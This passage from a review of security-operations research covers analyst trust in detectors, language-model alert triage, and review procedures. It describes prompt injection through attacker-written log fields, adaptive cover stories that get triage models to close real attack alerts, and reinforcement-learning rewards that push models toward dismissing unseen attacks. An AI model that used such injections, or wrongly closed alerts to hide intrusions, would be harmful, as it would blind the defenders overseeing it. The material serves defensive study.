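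| Attacker's model of trust | Teams | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula based on successes and failures | 12 | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12) |
| Neural network | 13 | Significantly lower (p < 0.01) |

The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05). This direct comparison is better evidence that the neural network helped than the two separate results are. The experiment doesn't test the simulation's prediction about fewer attacks, because the researchers compared two ways of choosing when to lie rather than two fixed numbers of lies. They also measured each team against its own first ten rounds and had no teams whose assistant stayed honest throughout, so tiredness or harder questions might explain some of the fall in scores.

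The teams facing the neural-network attacker learned to distrust the assistant, giving fewer and fewer points to its answers. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams also didn't learn to rely more on their best member. When the researchers replayed the games to several language models and asked them to divide the points in the teams' place, the attack lowered the models' scores too.

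SOC analysts would probably find such an attack harder to notice, since they don't learn the right answer after each alert. But a real attacker would usually lack that information too. The attacker in the study had to know who had been right in every round, and the researchers believe this makes the method largely ineffective in real settings. An intruder can rarely see which alerts an analyst closed, let alone how much the analyst trusted the detector.

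### Distrust that outlasts the attack

An attack can do further harm after the SOC has repaired the detector if analysts keep ignoring the detector. Malamas and Koutras saw signs of this in their simulated SOC, where participants triaged a series of alerts with recommendations from an AI system. People who saw mostly correct recommendations early on began to accept them almost automatically and made faster decisions. Those who saw misleading ones early tended to keep checking and overriding the system, even after it became more accurate. Trust often changed abruptly and then settled.

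Malamas and Koutras describe these patterns without giving effect sizes. They also state that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them met errors early. Perhaps only some noticed the errors. If so, those people may have been more sceptical from the start, and the early errors might not have caused their later overrides.

The study of persuasive text found much less carry-over. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong made almost no difference to people's trust in the next one, and trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. Fan and colleagues report that trust fell from 4.1 after one "detected" attack to nearly 2 after ten in a row, but they counted an attack as detected if the person gave it a low trust rating, so the longest runs come from people who gave low ratings anyway. The two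 studies' results may also differ because the questions in the text study jumped between unrelated subjects, while people in the simulated SOC used one tool for the same kind of task, which is closer to how a real SOC works.

How much lasting distrust costs depends on whether the system or the analyst is more accurate. Fan and colleagues compare a single attack on the first of n tasks with one on the last. They assume that the attack always causes an error, and that after an early attack the person never relies on the AI again. If the person's error rate is e_H and the AI's is e_M, the expected number of errors is

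- attack on the first task: 1 + (n − 1) × e_H
- attack on the last task: 1 + (n − 1) × e_M

With the error rates in the simulation, 10% for the person and 20% for the AI, an early attack leads to 1.9 errors in ten tasks and a late one to 2.8. Distrust helps here because the person does better alone. But if a repaired detector were wrong only 5% of the time, an early attack would lead to 10.9 errors over 100 tasks and a late one to about 6. The early attack would cause one error directly and about five more because analysts would stop using a detector that is more accurate than they are.

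Analysts also lose the benefit of accurate advice. If SOC analysts stopped looking at a repaired phishing agent's verdicts, they would raise about 210 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless emails, assuming that correctly labeling emails harmless helped them as much as it did analysts in Bono's trial.

Distrust could last a long time. In the example with the trust formula, an analyst needed 27 more correct verdicts to recover from one error. If analysts learned the true outcome of only one alert in 20, recovery would take about 540 alerts. An analyst who ignored the detector completely would see no successes, so their trust would never recover. Their distrust might also lead the team to silence the detector with an exclusion that nobody later removes.

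This gives an attacker a reason to cause errors that analysts notice. Musaffar and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues on attacks designed to reduce people's trust in an AI system and their reliance on it. An attacker might trigger obvious false alarms until a SOC's analysts stopped taking them seriously, then begin the real intrusion without having to evade the detector. This is plausible because Mink and colleagues' interviewees would readily abandon a noisy tool, but the experiments above didn't test it on working analysts.

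## Language models that close alerts before a person sees them

An analyst who distrusts a detector can still read its alerts unless software has already closed them. Microsoft's phishing agent closes reported emails that it classifies as harmless, and other systems use a large language model in the same way for security alerts in general. An attacker then only has to make the model classify an alert as harmless to hide an intrusion.

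### From alert to verdict

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, describes and tests a system of this kind. For the finance clerk's login, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The software sends the model the alert, its risk score and up to 25 of the logged events behind it.
2. It adds context from the organisation's own records, such as the clerk's role and usual working hours, and whether the laptop is in the company's inventory.
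3. The model returns a verdict (malicious, harmless or needs review), a confidence between 0 and 1, the ID numbers of the events it relied on, and a summary of one or two sentences.
4. A fixed rule outside the model decides what happens next. In the simplest version, a harmless verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert, and anything else goes to an analyst.

Other systems let the model look for its own evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) splits the work between three calls to a model. The first chooses database queries and keywords to search for, the second summarises the results, and the third gives a verdict or triggers one more round of searching. The third call receives only the summary, so it can't correct a summary that leaves out the attack.

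### Text that the attacker writes

Intruders write much of what a security log contains, because they choose their file names, the commands they run, the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. A language model reads this text as evidence, but its instructions are also text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. Planting text in data to steer a model is called prompt injection. Intruders can do this without access to the SOC, because the organisation's systems log their activity automatically.

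Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. They had the model either label log entries or summarise them. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of them malicious, and added misleading text to one field of each malicious entry. The table gives the share of malicious entries on which the attack succeeded, first without defences and then across three sets of defences.

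| Planted text | Labels, no defence | Labels, with defences | Summaries, no defence | Summaries, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to the model | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0–15% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 15–33% | 49% | 24–44% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 16–22% | 96% | 27–75% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three defences marked every field as untrusted data. The simplest did only that, another also filtered out suspicious phrases, and the third also limited the model's answer to a fixed set of options. Limiting the answer didn't help against false claims of authority, which succeeded 33% of the time with the limit and 15% of the time with marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a limit on the answer can't stop the model from reading the claim first.

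The misleading summaries usually omitted the attack or understated it, and rarely labeled it harmless. A SOC that checked only for harmless labels would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. A system that bases its verdict on a summary, like the one Eilertsen and colleagues built, may be especially vulnerable to planted text, although nobody has tested this on their system.

Pandey and Bhujang don't report how the model labeled the same entries without planted text, so ordinary errors could account for part of the 68%. That part is probably small, because the model labeled none of the entries containing direct orders as harmless. But an order to ignore an attack may itself have made those entries look suspicious.

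Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they studied planted text in network logs, in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Canale cites a success rate of up to 88% from their work. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster from the software company Salesforce, Seymour describes how attackers could also use planted text to start decoy investigations, prevent the model from reaching any conclusion, or turn the model's tools against the organisation.

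### How many attacks the model closes

Even without planted text, a model can close alerts about real attacks. Canale measures this in a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 35 sources of logs and about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them. Canale compares systems by the share of attacks they find with at most ten false positives a day.

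In the main test of language-model triage, detectors found 39 of 73 attacks over a day and a half. Two Google models then triaged the alerts using the simple rule described above.

| | Detectors alone | With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | With Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
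| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Attacks found | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Attacks found within ten false positives a day | 30 | 22 | 27 |

The models closed about 90% of the false positives. They also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks the detectors had found. They closed a larger share of the individual alerts that showed an attack, but some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open.

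The detectors found all 39 attacks but produced about 33 false positives a day, so the last row gives a fairer comparison. If the SOC had dropped the lowest-scoring alerts until ten false positives a day remained, it would have found 30 attacks, more than with either model. Canale chose that cutoff using the correct answers, so a real SOC might do a little worse. On this test, the models shortened the analysts' queue but didn't help them find more attacks.

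Both models cited only events that existed, and on real attacks, more than half of the events they cited were part of the attack. Checking that the cited events exist would therefore not reveal a wrong verdict.

### Cover stories

Canale also planted text in fields an attacker could write. The model's instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data, and direct orders in the planted text hardly worked. Even when the orders appeared in every field the attacker could write across an attack's events, they caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none.

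An attacker that could revise its planted text did better. Canale had a second language model write the text, see the verdict and try again. Without planted text, Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test. The attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27 within eight attempts, including 6 on the first. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without planted text. The attacker got it to close 4 more on the first attempt but no others in the next three. Gemini 4 doesn't always give the same answer twice, so chance may explain some of the 4 additional closures.

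The successful texts were cover stories, which disguised the attack as a benign trigger such as routine maintenance or approved work. A model can follow its instruction to treat a field as data and still use false information in that field as if it were true.

An intruder can rarely see a triage model's verdicts, so the figures for repeated attempts may overstate the danger. More than 80% of attempts also made the model label the case malicious, which would alert a real SOC. But the first attempts needed no feedback, and an attacker could practice privately on the same commercial model.

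### Why reinforcement learning led to more closures

A SOC that doesn't want to send its logs to an outside company can train its own small model. Canale trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,208 labeled alerts or a subset of them, first on the correct answers (supervised training) and then using rewards for the model's own answers (reinforcement learning). To see how the model would handle new attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training data.

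| Training | Alerts from unseen attack types closed | Alerts from familiar attack types closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning made the model close more of everything, and unseen attacks suffered most. The rewards suggest a reason. Leaving aside smaller rewards for citing the right events, they were:

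| Model's answer | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (close it) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are

- harmless: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- needs review: 0.5p
- malicious: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing the alert earns the highest reward when p is below 0.4, and asking for a review is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. Under the escalation formula in the section on scores, a threshold of 40% means that a missed attack counts as only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. A model may well assign a probability below 40% to a type of attack it has never seen, and these rewards then teach it to close the alert.

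Canale presents this as a hypothesis because the trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, which leaves their real estimates of p unknown. A direct test raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which should have lowered the threshold to about 15%. Closures of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another.

The training method may explain why the penalty had so little effect. It generates eight answers to each alert and compares them:

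advantage = (reward − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. If the model closes the alert for a real attack in one of eight answers and asks for a review in the other seven, the closure's advantage is −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. The penalty's size affects the advantages only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards.

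The finding also depends heavily on one type of attack, the misuse of emergency access, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts from unseen types. In a single run where the training data included every attack type, reinforcement learning cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, so it does not always increase them. The second supervised pass looks like the safer choice, since it reduced wrongful closures without letting more false positives through.

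### A policy that decides first

Canale concludes that a fixed policy should limit what the model may close. In the recommended system, an alert goes straight to an analyst if it comes from a rare and severe signal or has a risk score of at least 0.9. The model evaluates the rest and can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The system also uses better detectors, which link related accounts, devices and services, so one attack often raises alerts on several of them.

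Over three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of the 127 to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It also closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but it left at least one other alert open for each attack, so none of the 25 was hidden from analysts.

The adaptive attacker then targeted seven of the 25 attacks and erased none. It twice got the model to close the targeted alert, but both times the attack had another alert that the planted text couldn't reach. An eighth attack had only one alert, and Gemini 4 closed it without any planted text when Canale ran it again.

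These counts are too small to show that the system is safe. With no losses among 25 attacks, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and with none among seven it could be 35%. On three new simulations, the detectors found 128 of 216 attacks and the model closed the alerts for four of those, leaving 124 (57% of all attacks) for a person to see.

The system did much worse on attack types that Canale had held back when tuning the detection rules. In the first three simulations it found 14 of 81 such attacks (17%), compared with 113 of 128 (88%) for the other types. The model didn't cause this gap. The detectors had raised no alerts for the missed attacks, so a policy that stops the model from closing alerts couldn't have helped.

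Much of the improvement also came from the detectors. In one simulation, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked behind simpler detectors, compared with 67% in the recommended system. Without the limits on confidence and risk, analysts missed only four more attacks over three simulations. The confidence limit is useless if the model's stated confidence is always high. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the version of the small model that had been through one supervised pass, which always gave its confidence as 0.9. That model kept 15 of the 25 attacks from reaching analysts.

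An attacker might get around the policy by keeping an intrusion quiet enough to raise only one alert, with a risk below 0.9. The adaptive attacker in the study could change only text, so the results don't show how well the system would withstand this tactic.

Canale, the paper's only author, was testing an architecture from their own earlier essay. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which every system keeps complete logs, and Canale describes the positive results as best cases. The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size would. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detection systems found the activity of a team of testers only once when limited to 100 false positives a day. The code and results are public, so others can check them.

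### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

An independent study with a different model and different data found that the model wrongly dismissed a similar share of attack alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed recorded logs of a four-day attack and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. Although nobody was trying to mislead it, the model wrongly dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts with all five, and 70% with the worst. Canale's models closed 36% and 53% of the alerts that showed an attack.

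Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. With one approach, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own work led to more errors. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

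Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the event is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other approaches.

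The test data were unusually easy to separate, though. Two rules for failed web requests raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a SOC could have caught 98% of the attack alerts by escalating everything from those two rules. AIDA missed only one of about 20 attack alerts in a second recording, but both recordings come from the same collection.

The improvement in catching attacks probably came from how the first agent gathered and recorded evidence rather than from the challenge stage. In the main test, the deciding agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the first agent had proposed escalating. In a smaller test, the first agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system.

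AIDA's one miss on the second recording came after the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search found nothing beyond the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss the alert. An intruder might cause such misses deliberately by using a new name or address at every step, but the study didn't test that.

All of these experiments used simulated or recorded attacks, so they can't show how often intruders try to mislead triage models. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found persistent gaps in tests against attackers and in evidence from working SOCs.

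### What changes for the analyst

Analysts in the Microsoft trial often overruled harmless verdicts that were wrong. If a model closes the alert before analysts see it, they have no verdict to question. The only trace of the error is a closed record, which may contain a plausible summary and the ID numbers of real events.

The SOC's own figures may even improve. Suppose a model triages the example queue of 1,090 alerts, closing 90% of the false alarms and 36% to 53% of the real alerts, as in Canale's main test. (Those rates come from a queue in which more than half of the alerts were real, so this is only an illustration.)

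| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the day's queue | 1,090 | about 143–158 |
| Real alerts in the queue | 90 | about 43–58 |
| Precision | 8% | about 30–37% |
| Time to review everything | 91 hours | about 12–13 hours |

The detector would look about four times as precise to the analysts as it had before, and nothing in the queue would show that 32 to 47 real alerts were missing.

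An understaffed SOC could still benefit from this. Without the model, a team with time to examine 500 randomly chosen alerts would see about 41 real ones. With the model, it could examine all 43 to 58 real alerts that remain open in less than a third of that time, and use the rest to hunt for attacks or audit closed alerts.

The tradeoff is much worse when an intruder has a cover story that gets the model to close the alerts. Without the model, each of the intruder's alerts has a 46% chance of reaching a person, so a second or third alert makes discovery more likely. With the model, none of them reaches a person, and if the model's output is consistent, the same story will probably work again.

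## Procedures that help analysts catch wrong alerts

Hardening a detector, muting less urgent alerts and limiting what a model may close all change which alerts reach an analyst. A SOC can also change how people investigate those alerts and check closed ones.

The main drawback of these procedures is the time they take. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, reports on a survey by ISC2, a professional body, of 856 security professionals who work with AI. Of these, 63% said they now spend more time reviewing and validating AI output, and 89% had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome at their organisation. The answers don't show how much time the checking took or how many errors it caught.

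### Structured investigation

In *Give Me Structure*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested whether junior analysts make better decisions when they gather evidence in a set order. The researchers worked with three experienced analysts to draw up 13 checks for network alerts, and grouped them into the four types of information described in the first section: relevance, additional alerts, context and attack evidence. The checks cover what to look up, and the analyst still makes the decision.

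Ten interns working as tier-1 analysts at a commercial SOC took part. Five followed the process and five worked as usual. Each intern judged 80 alerts from a set of 200, and two interns in each group judged each alert. Of the 200 alerts, 178 came from a real network and 22 from recorded malware attacks that the researchers replayed into the SOC's sensors. A tier-2 analyst independently judged 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from the attacks, and the accuracy figures cover only those 50.

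| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All decisions correct | 92% | 82% |

The difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.035). But the researchers put the first five interns they recruited in the process group and the next five in the other, so the groups may have differed in ability. Accuracy in the second group ranged from 70% to 90%, and one or two strong or weak interns could account for much of the difference between the groups.

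The table may also understate the false alarms. On the 150 alerts that the tier-2 analyst didn't judge, interns using the process escalated 25 times in 300 decisions, while the other interns escalated 15 times. None of the replayed attacks was among those alerts, so most of the extra escalations were probably unnecessary.

The interns' notes suggest why the process helped. Those without it typically dismissed an alert after a single check. One closed a genuine botnet alert because the connection contained only ten packets, fewer than the cut-off of 50 used for password-guessing alerts. Two others dismissed an alert of a type that was usually false, while interns using the process noticed that the same address had triggered another, more serious alert.

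The experiment didn't measure how long investigations took, but a rough calculation shows how much extra time would be worthwhile. If a team can't finish its queue, the number of attacks it catches is proportional to the share it recognises divided by the time it spends on each alert. The process raised that share from 66% to 89%, so the team would catch more attacks as long as investigations took less than about 34% longer. If an alert normally takes five minutes, the limit is about 6.7 minutes.

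The experiment did not include manipulated alerts. In principle, an attacker who changes one detail should find it harder to fool an analyst who checks several. But one step in the process is to check how often the same alert has turned out to be false, and an attacker could exploit this by spending weeks triggering the alert with harmless activity, so that a real one looks like another false alarm.

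### A tool that prompts for missing evidence

In their later field study, Kersten and colleagues built the same process into the SOC's alert screen. The tool has a tab for each type of information, fills in some details automatically and runs searches for related alerts when the analyst clicks a check. Four new interns used it on 18 alerts, ten of them from attacks, with two interns investigating each alert. The researchers compared these 36 investigations with those of the five interns who had worked unaided about a year earlier.

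The tool's users looked for additional alerts in 89% of investigations, compared with 48% for the earlier group. They also needed fewer steps on attack alerts, with a median of 5.5 compared with 8 (p = 0.031). The median for harmless alerts was about four steps in both groups, and some interns kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss the alert.

These figures are counts of the steps that interns spoke aloud, not clock time, and the researchers report no accuracy results for the tool. In the example queue, where about 1,000 of 1,090 alerts are false, cutting steps only on attack alerts would remove roughly 5% of the total. The tool's value against manipulation would have to come from the wider range of evidence. Both studies took place at the same SOC and used alerts with identical counts in every category, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

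### ContextBuddy

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which evidence to show analysts. The assistant records the types of context that analysts consulted, such as packet counts or the content of a connection, and suggests the most useful ones for each new alert. It shows how the evidence counts for or against each type of attack but doesn't recommend a verdict.

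Thirteen people tried ContextBuddy. None were SOC analysts, and only one had ever used an intrusion detector. They classified four alerts with all the data on screen, four with only the data that ContextBuddy selected, and four while free to switch between the two views. Each set contained one attack that a classifier had missed and one harmless event that it had wrongly flagged.

| | All data | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
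|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Correct on the missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Correct on the false alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

People were 21.1 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.008) and worked 24% faster with ContextBuddy's selection. The accuracy gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them about the false alarm and only one about the missed attack. Participants always did the free-choice condition last, so tiredness may have contributed to its poor results. Professionals might also make better use of the extra data.

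The researchers had no records of real analysts, so they trained ContextBuddy on simulated ones, which were programs that learned to classify network events by trial and error. In a separate test, ContextBuddy's help raised the programs' F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 2.5% on one public dataset and 9% on another. The programs accepted extra context whenever it made them more confident, and in about 15 cases this led them to reverse a correct decision. In four of those cases, they dismissed an attack they had already recognised.

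Neither test included an attacker, and an assistant like this could help one. If analysts usually check the location and device for an unusual login, the assistant will learn to show those two details. An intruder who has imitated the clerk's location and device then benefits from a screen that leaves out the new mail-forwarding rule. Showing fewer details saves time, but it also gives analysts fewer chances to notice an inconsistency. An attacker could also try to influence what the assistant learns by triggering harmless alerts that analysts can resolve from one convenient field.

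### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

One remedy is to require at least one check against a source that the attacker can't write to. For the clerk's login, the sources differ a good deal:

| Source | What an intruder with the clerk's password could do to it |
|---|---|
| Browser and device details in the login record | Choose them |
| A language model's summary of the alert | Influence it through text in the logs |
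| The mail server's list of forwarding rules | Choose a rule's name, but not easily hide the rule |
| A phone call to the clerk on a number already on file | Usually nothing |

Two tools that read the same login record count as one source. The mail server is a better check than a second tool reading that record, unless the intruder has also taken over the server.

Analysts already check sources outside the SIEM, but more often for some alerts than others. In the unaided part of the field study by Kersten and colleagues, interns used outside tools such as VirusTotal to look for attack evidence in 80% of investigations of attack alerts and 35% of investigations of harmless ones. This difference is sensible when alerts haven't been manipulated, because a failed connection may be enough to resolve an alert immediately. But an attacker could exploit it by making an alert look routine, so that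 analysts are less likely to check it with outside tools.

The study shows that analysts can fit such checks into their ordinary work, but it didn't compare decisions made with and without them. Outside sources can also fail together with the detector, as when the same added imports fooled many antivirus engines. A reputation service may have no record of a web address that the attacker registered yesterday.

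Software can reduce the effort of checking several sources. Banstola and colleagues built their AI companion after seeing analysts repeatedly gather evidence from separate systems by hand. But if such a tool chooses every source, an attacker who manipulates it may also control what the analyst sees.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

An analyst who records a judgement before seeing the machine's verdict can't simply copy it. This idea comes mainly from research outside security. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which delaying a recommendation reduced overreliance on AI, but they warn that the delay may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

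The risk may depend on expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which novices tended to follow poor advice while experts tended to discount good advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore a correct AI finding when it contradicted their own first diagnosis. Asking for a first diagnosis could make this more likely. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers. They caution that much of the research on people working with AI tested novices on general tasks and might not hold for security work.

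No security experiment seems to have compared judging an alert before seeing the AI's verdict with judging it afterwards. Rajhans recorded how often participants changed an initial judgement after reading an AI's explanation, but every participant judged first. The study also doesn't separate changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one.

In Bono's trial, the Control group judged the emails without any verdict. Compared with the analysts who saw the agent's verdict, this group caught more of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless, but it also raised more false alarms. If one in 20 emails with a harmless verdict is an attack, as in the trial, that works out to about 14 additional false alarms for each additional attack caught.

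Most SOCs wouldn't have time to do that for every alert. They might show the verdict afterwards and let analysts revise their answers, which would remove some of the false alarms. But analysts would also dismiss some attacks they had caught, since the pathologists who had first judged their images alone still abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. Alternatively, a second analyst could settle every disagreement with the machine. At the Control group's rates, the second analyst would have to check about 37% of the emails with harmless verdicts. A SOC could limit the extra work by using the method only on high-risk alerts or on a random sample.

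### Random review of closed alerts

Alerts that software closes need a different check because no analyst sees them. The SOC can have people review a random sample. Random selection helps because an attacker who knew which alerts the SOC always reviews could avoid triggering those.

Suppose that software has wrongly closed n alerts, each from a different attack. The SOC reviews a share q of all closed alerts, and a reviewer who opens one of these recognises the attack with probability d. The chance of finding any particular attack is then qd, the chance of missing it is 1 − qd, and the chance of missing all n is (1 − qd)ⁿ. Therefore

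chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

The Microsoft trial offers two possible values for d: 0.54 for analysts who saw the false verdict and 0.83 for those who saw none. With ten hidden attacks, the formula gives these results:

| Share of closed alerts reviewed | Reviewer sees the verdict (d = 0.54) | Reviewer doesn't (d = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 35% |
| 10% | 43% | 58% |
| 20% | 68% | 84% |

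These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that the trial's results for phishing emails carry over to other alerts and that each attack is discovered independently of the others. If all the attacks use the same cover story, a reviewer who believes it once may believe it every time. In the extreme case, where reviewers either always or never see through the story, the chance of discovery can't exceed d, however many attacks there are. With 100 hidden attacks, a 5% review and d = 0.54, the chance would be about 54% instead of the 94% that the formula gives.

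Random review is much better at finding a repeated failure than a single one. In the previous section's example, a language model closed roughly 940 alerts a day, including 32 to 47 raised by real attacks. Reviewing a random 5%, or about 47 alerts, would take four hours and find at least one real attack alert on 58% to 86% of days, enough to reveal a widespread problem fairly soon. But a quiet intrusion that raised a single alert would have only a 3% to 4% chance of being discovered.

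The higher value of d is also hard to achieve. If reviewers know that the sample contains only closed alerts, they know the machine's verdict even when the screen doesn't show it. To hide the verdict, a SOC would have to mix the sampled alerts, unlabeled, into the ordinary queue. If analysts then behaved like the trial's Control group, they would escalate more harmless alerts.

Several security companies describe reviews of this kind. Tevet (2025) says in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that the company's analysts check a random 5% of the alerts its system processes. PwC, advertising a product that reviews every ticket, says reviewers usually sample about 10% of closed tickets. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes using ISO 2859-1, an industrial standard for inspecting batches of goods, to choose the sample size and decide how many errors count as a failure. These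 are companies' accounts of their own methods or products, and they aren't evidence of how many missed attacks a review finds.

InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes inspections that become stricter when measured quality falls and lighter when it stays stable. This saves work if errors are accidental. But if an attacker's cover story fools reviewers, measured quality stays high and the SOC inspects less. A fixed minimum sample would limit that risk.

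### Planted test alerts

A SOC can measure how often its reviewers recognise an attack by planting attacks itself. It can't measure this from real incidents alone, because it doesn't know about the attacks its reviewers missed.

The experiment by Kersten and colleagues shows that this kind of test is practical. They replayed attacks with SAIBERSOC, a tool that Rosso and colleagues published in 2020 for evaluating SOCs with synthetic attacks, and changed the addresses to fit the monitored network. No computer came under attack, and the test didn't disturb daily operations because they ran it in a copy of the SOC's environment.

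Planted attacks can test software as well. A SOC could replay an attack with a plausible but false explanation that the activity was maintenance, then check whether its triage model closes the alert. If the model closed none of 60 such alerts, its failure rate on similar attacks would probably be below 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit), but this estimate wouldn't apply to attacks with a more convincing explanation.

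Regular tests might also keep reviewers attentive, because people tend to miss attacks when they are rare. In the example, a daily sample of 47 closed alerts would contain only about two real attack alerts, and adding five planted alerts would raise the malicious share from about 4% to 13%. Kersten and colleagues used planted attacks to assess analysts, not to train them, so their results don't show whether tests improve performance on real attacks. In the experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who had practised on more attacks later recognised more of them, which gives the idea some indirect support.

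Each test takes analyst time, and a realistic one may trigger an unnecessary response unless a senior colleague knows about it. The SOC also has to keep test alerts out of its training data. Otherwise a triage model could learn to recognise the tests instead of real attacks, and the test results would overstate how well the SOC is protected.

### Warning analysts that a detector may be compromised

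When a SOC suspects that an attacker has found a way past a detector, it can warn analysts not to rely on the detector's verdicts. Bono gave analysts a milder warning, telling them that about 5% of the alerts the agent labeled harmless were real attacks. They still missed 46% of the attacks with that label. Every analyst who saw the agent's verdicts also saw its accuracy figures, so the trial can't show whether analysts would have missed more attacks without the figures.

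Banstola and colleagues went further, briefing analysts on the AI companion's limitations and telling them to treat its output as support for their decision rather than as an authority. Analysts still reused its output in more than 90% of cases, though this may have been justified. Neither study tested the effect of warning analysts that someone had deliberately compromised the system.

A specific warning could change a decision by lowering the amount of evidence an analyst needs. Under the trial's scoring rules, evidence had to be 4.75 times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless email to outweigh a harmless verdict that was 95% reliable. If a warning lowers the analyst's trust in the verdict to 90%, the evidence needs to be only 2.25 times as likely. At 80%, any evidence more likely to come from an attack than from a harmless email is enough.

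The same warning would produce many more false alarms if it applied to every verdict, so it should name the affected alerts and an independent source to check, such as "Since Monday, harmless verdicts on new mail-forwarding rules may be wrong; check the mail server." The SOC also needs to withdraw the warning once it has repaired the detector. Showing analysts how the repaired detector performs on planted attacks would give them a reason to trust it again. They might not get that reason from everyday work if they had stopped looking at the detector's verdicts.
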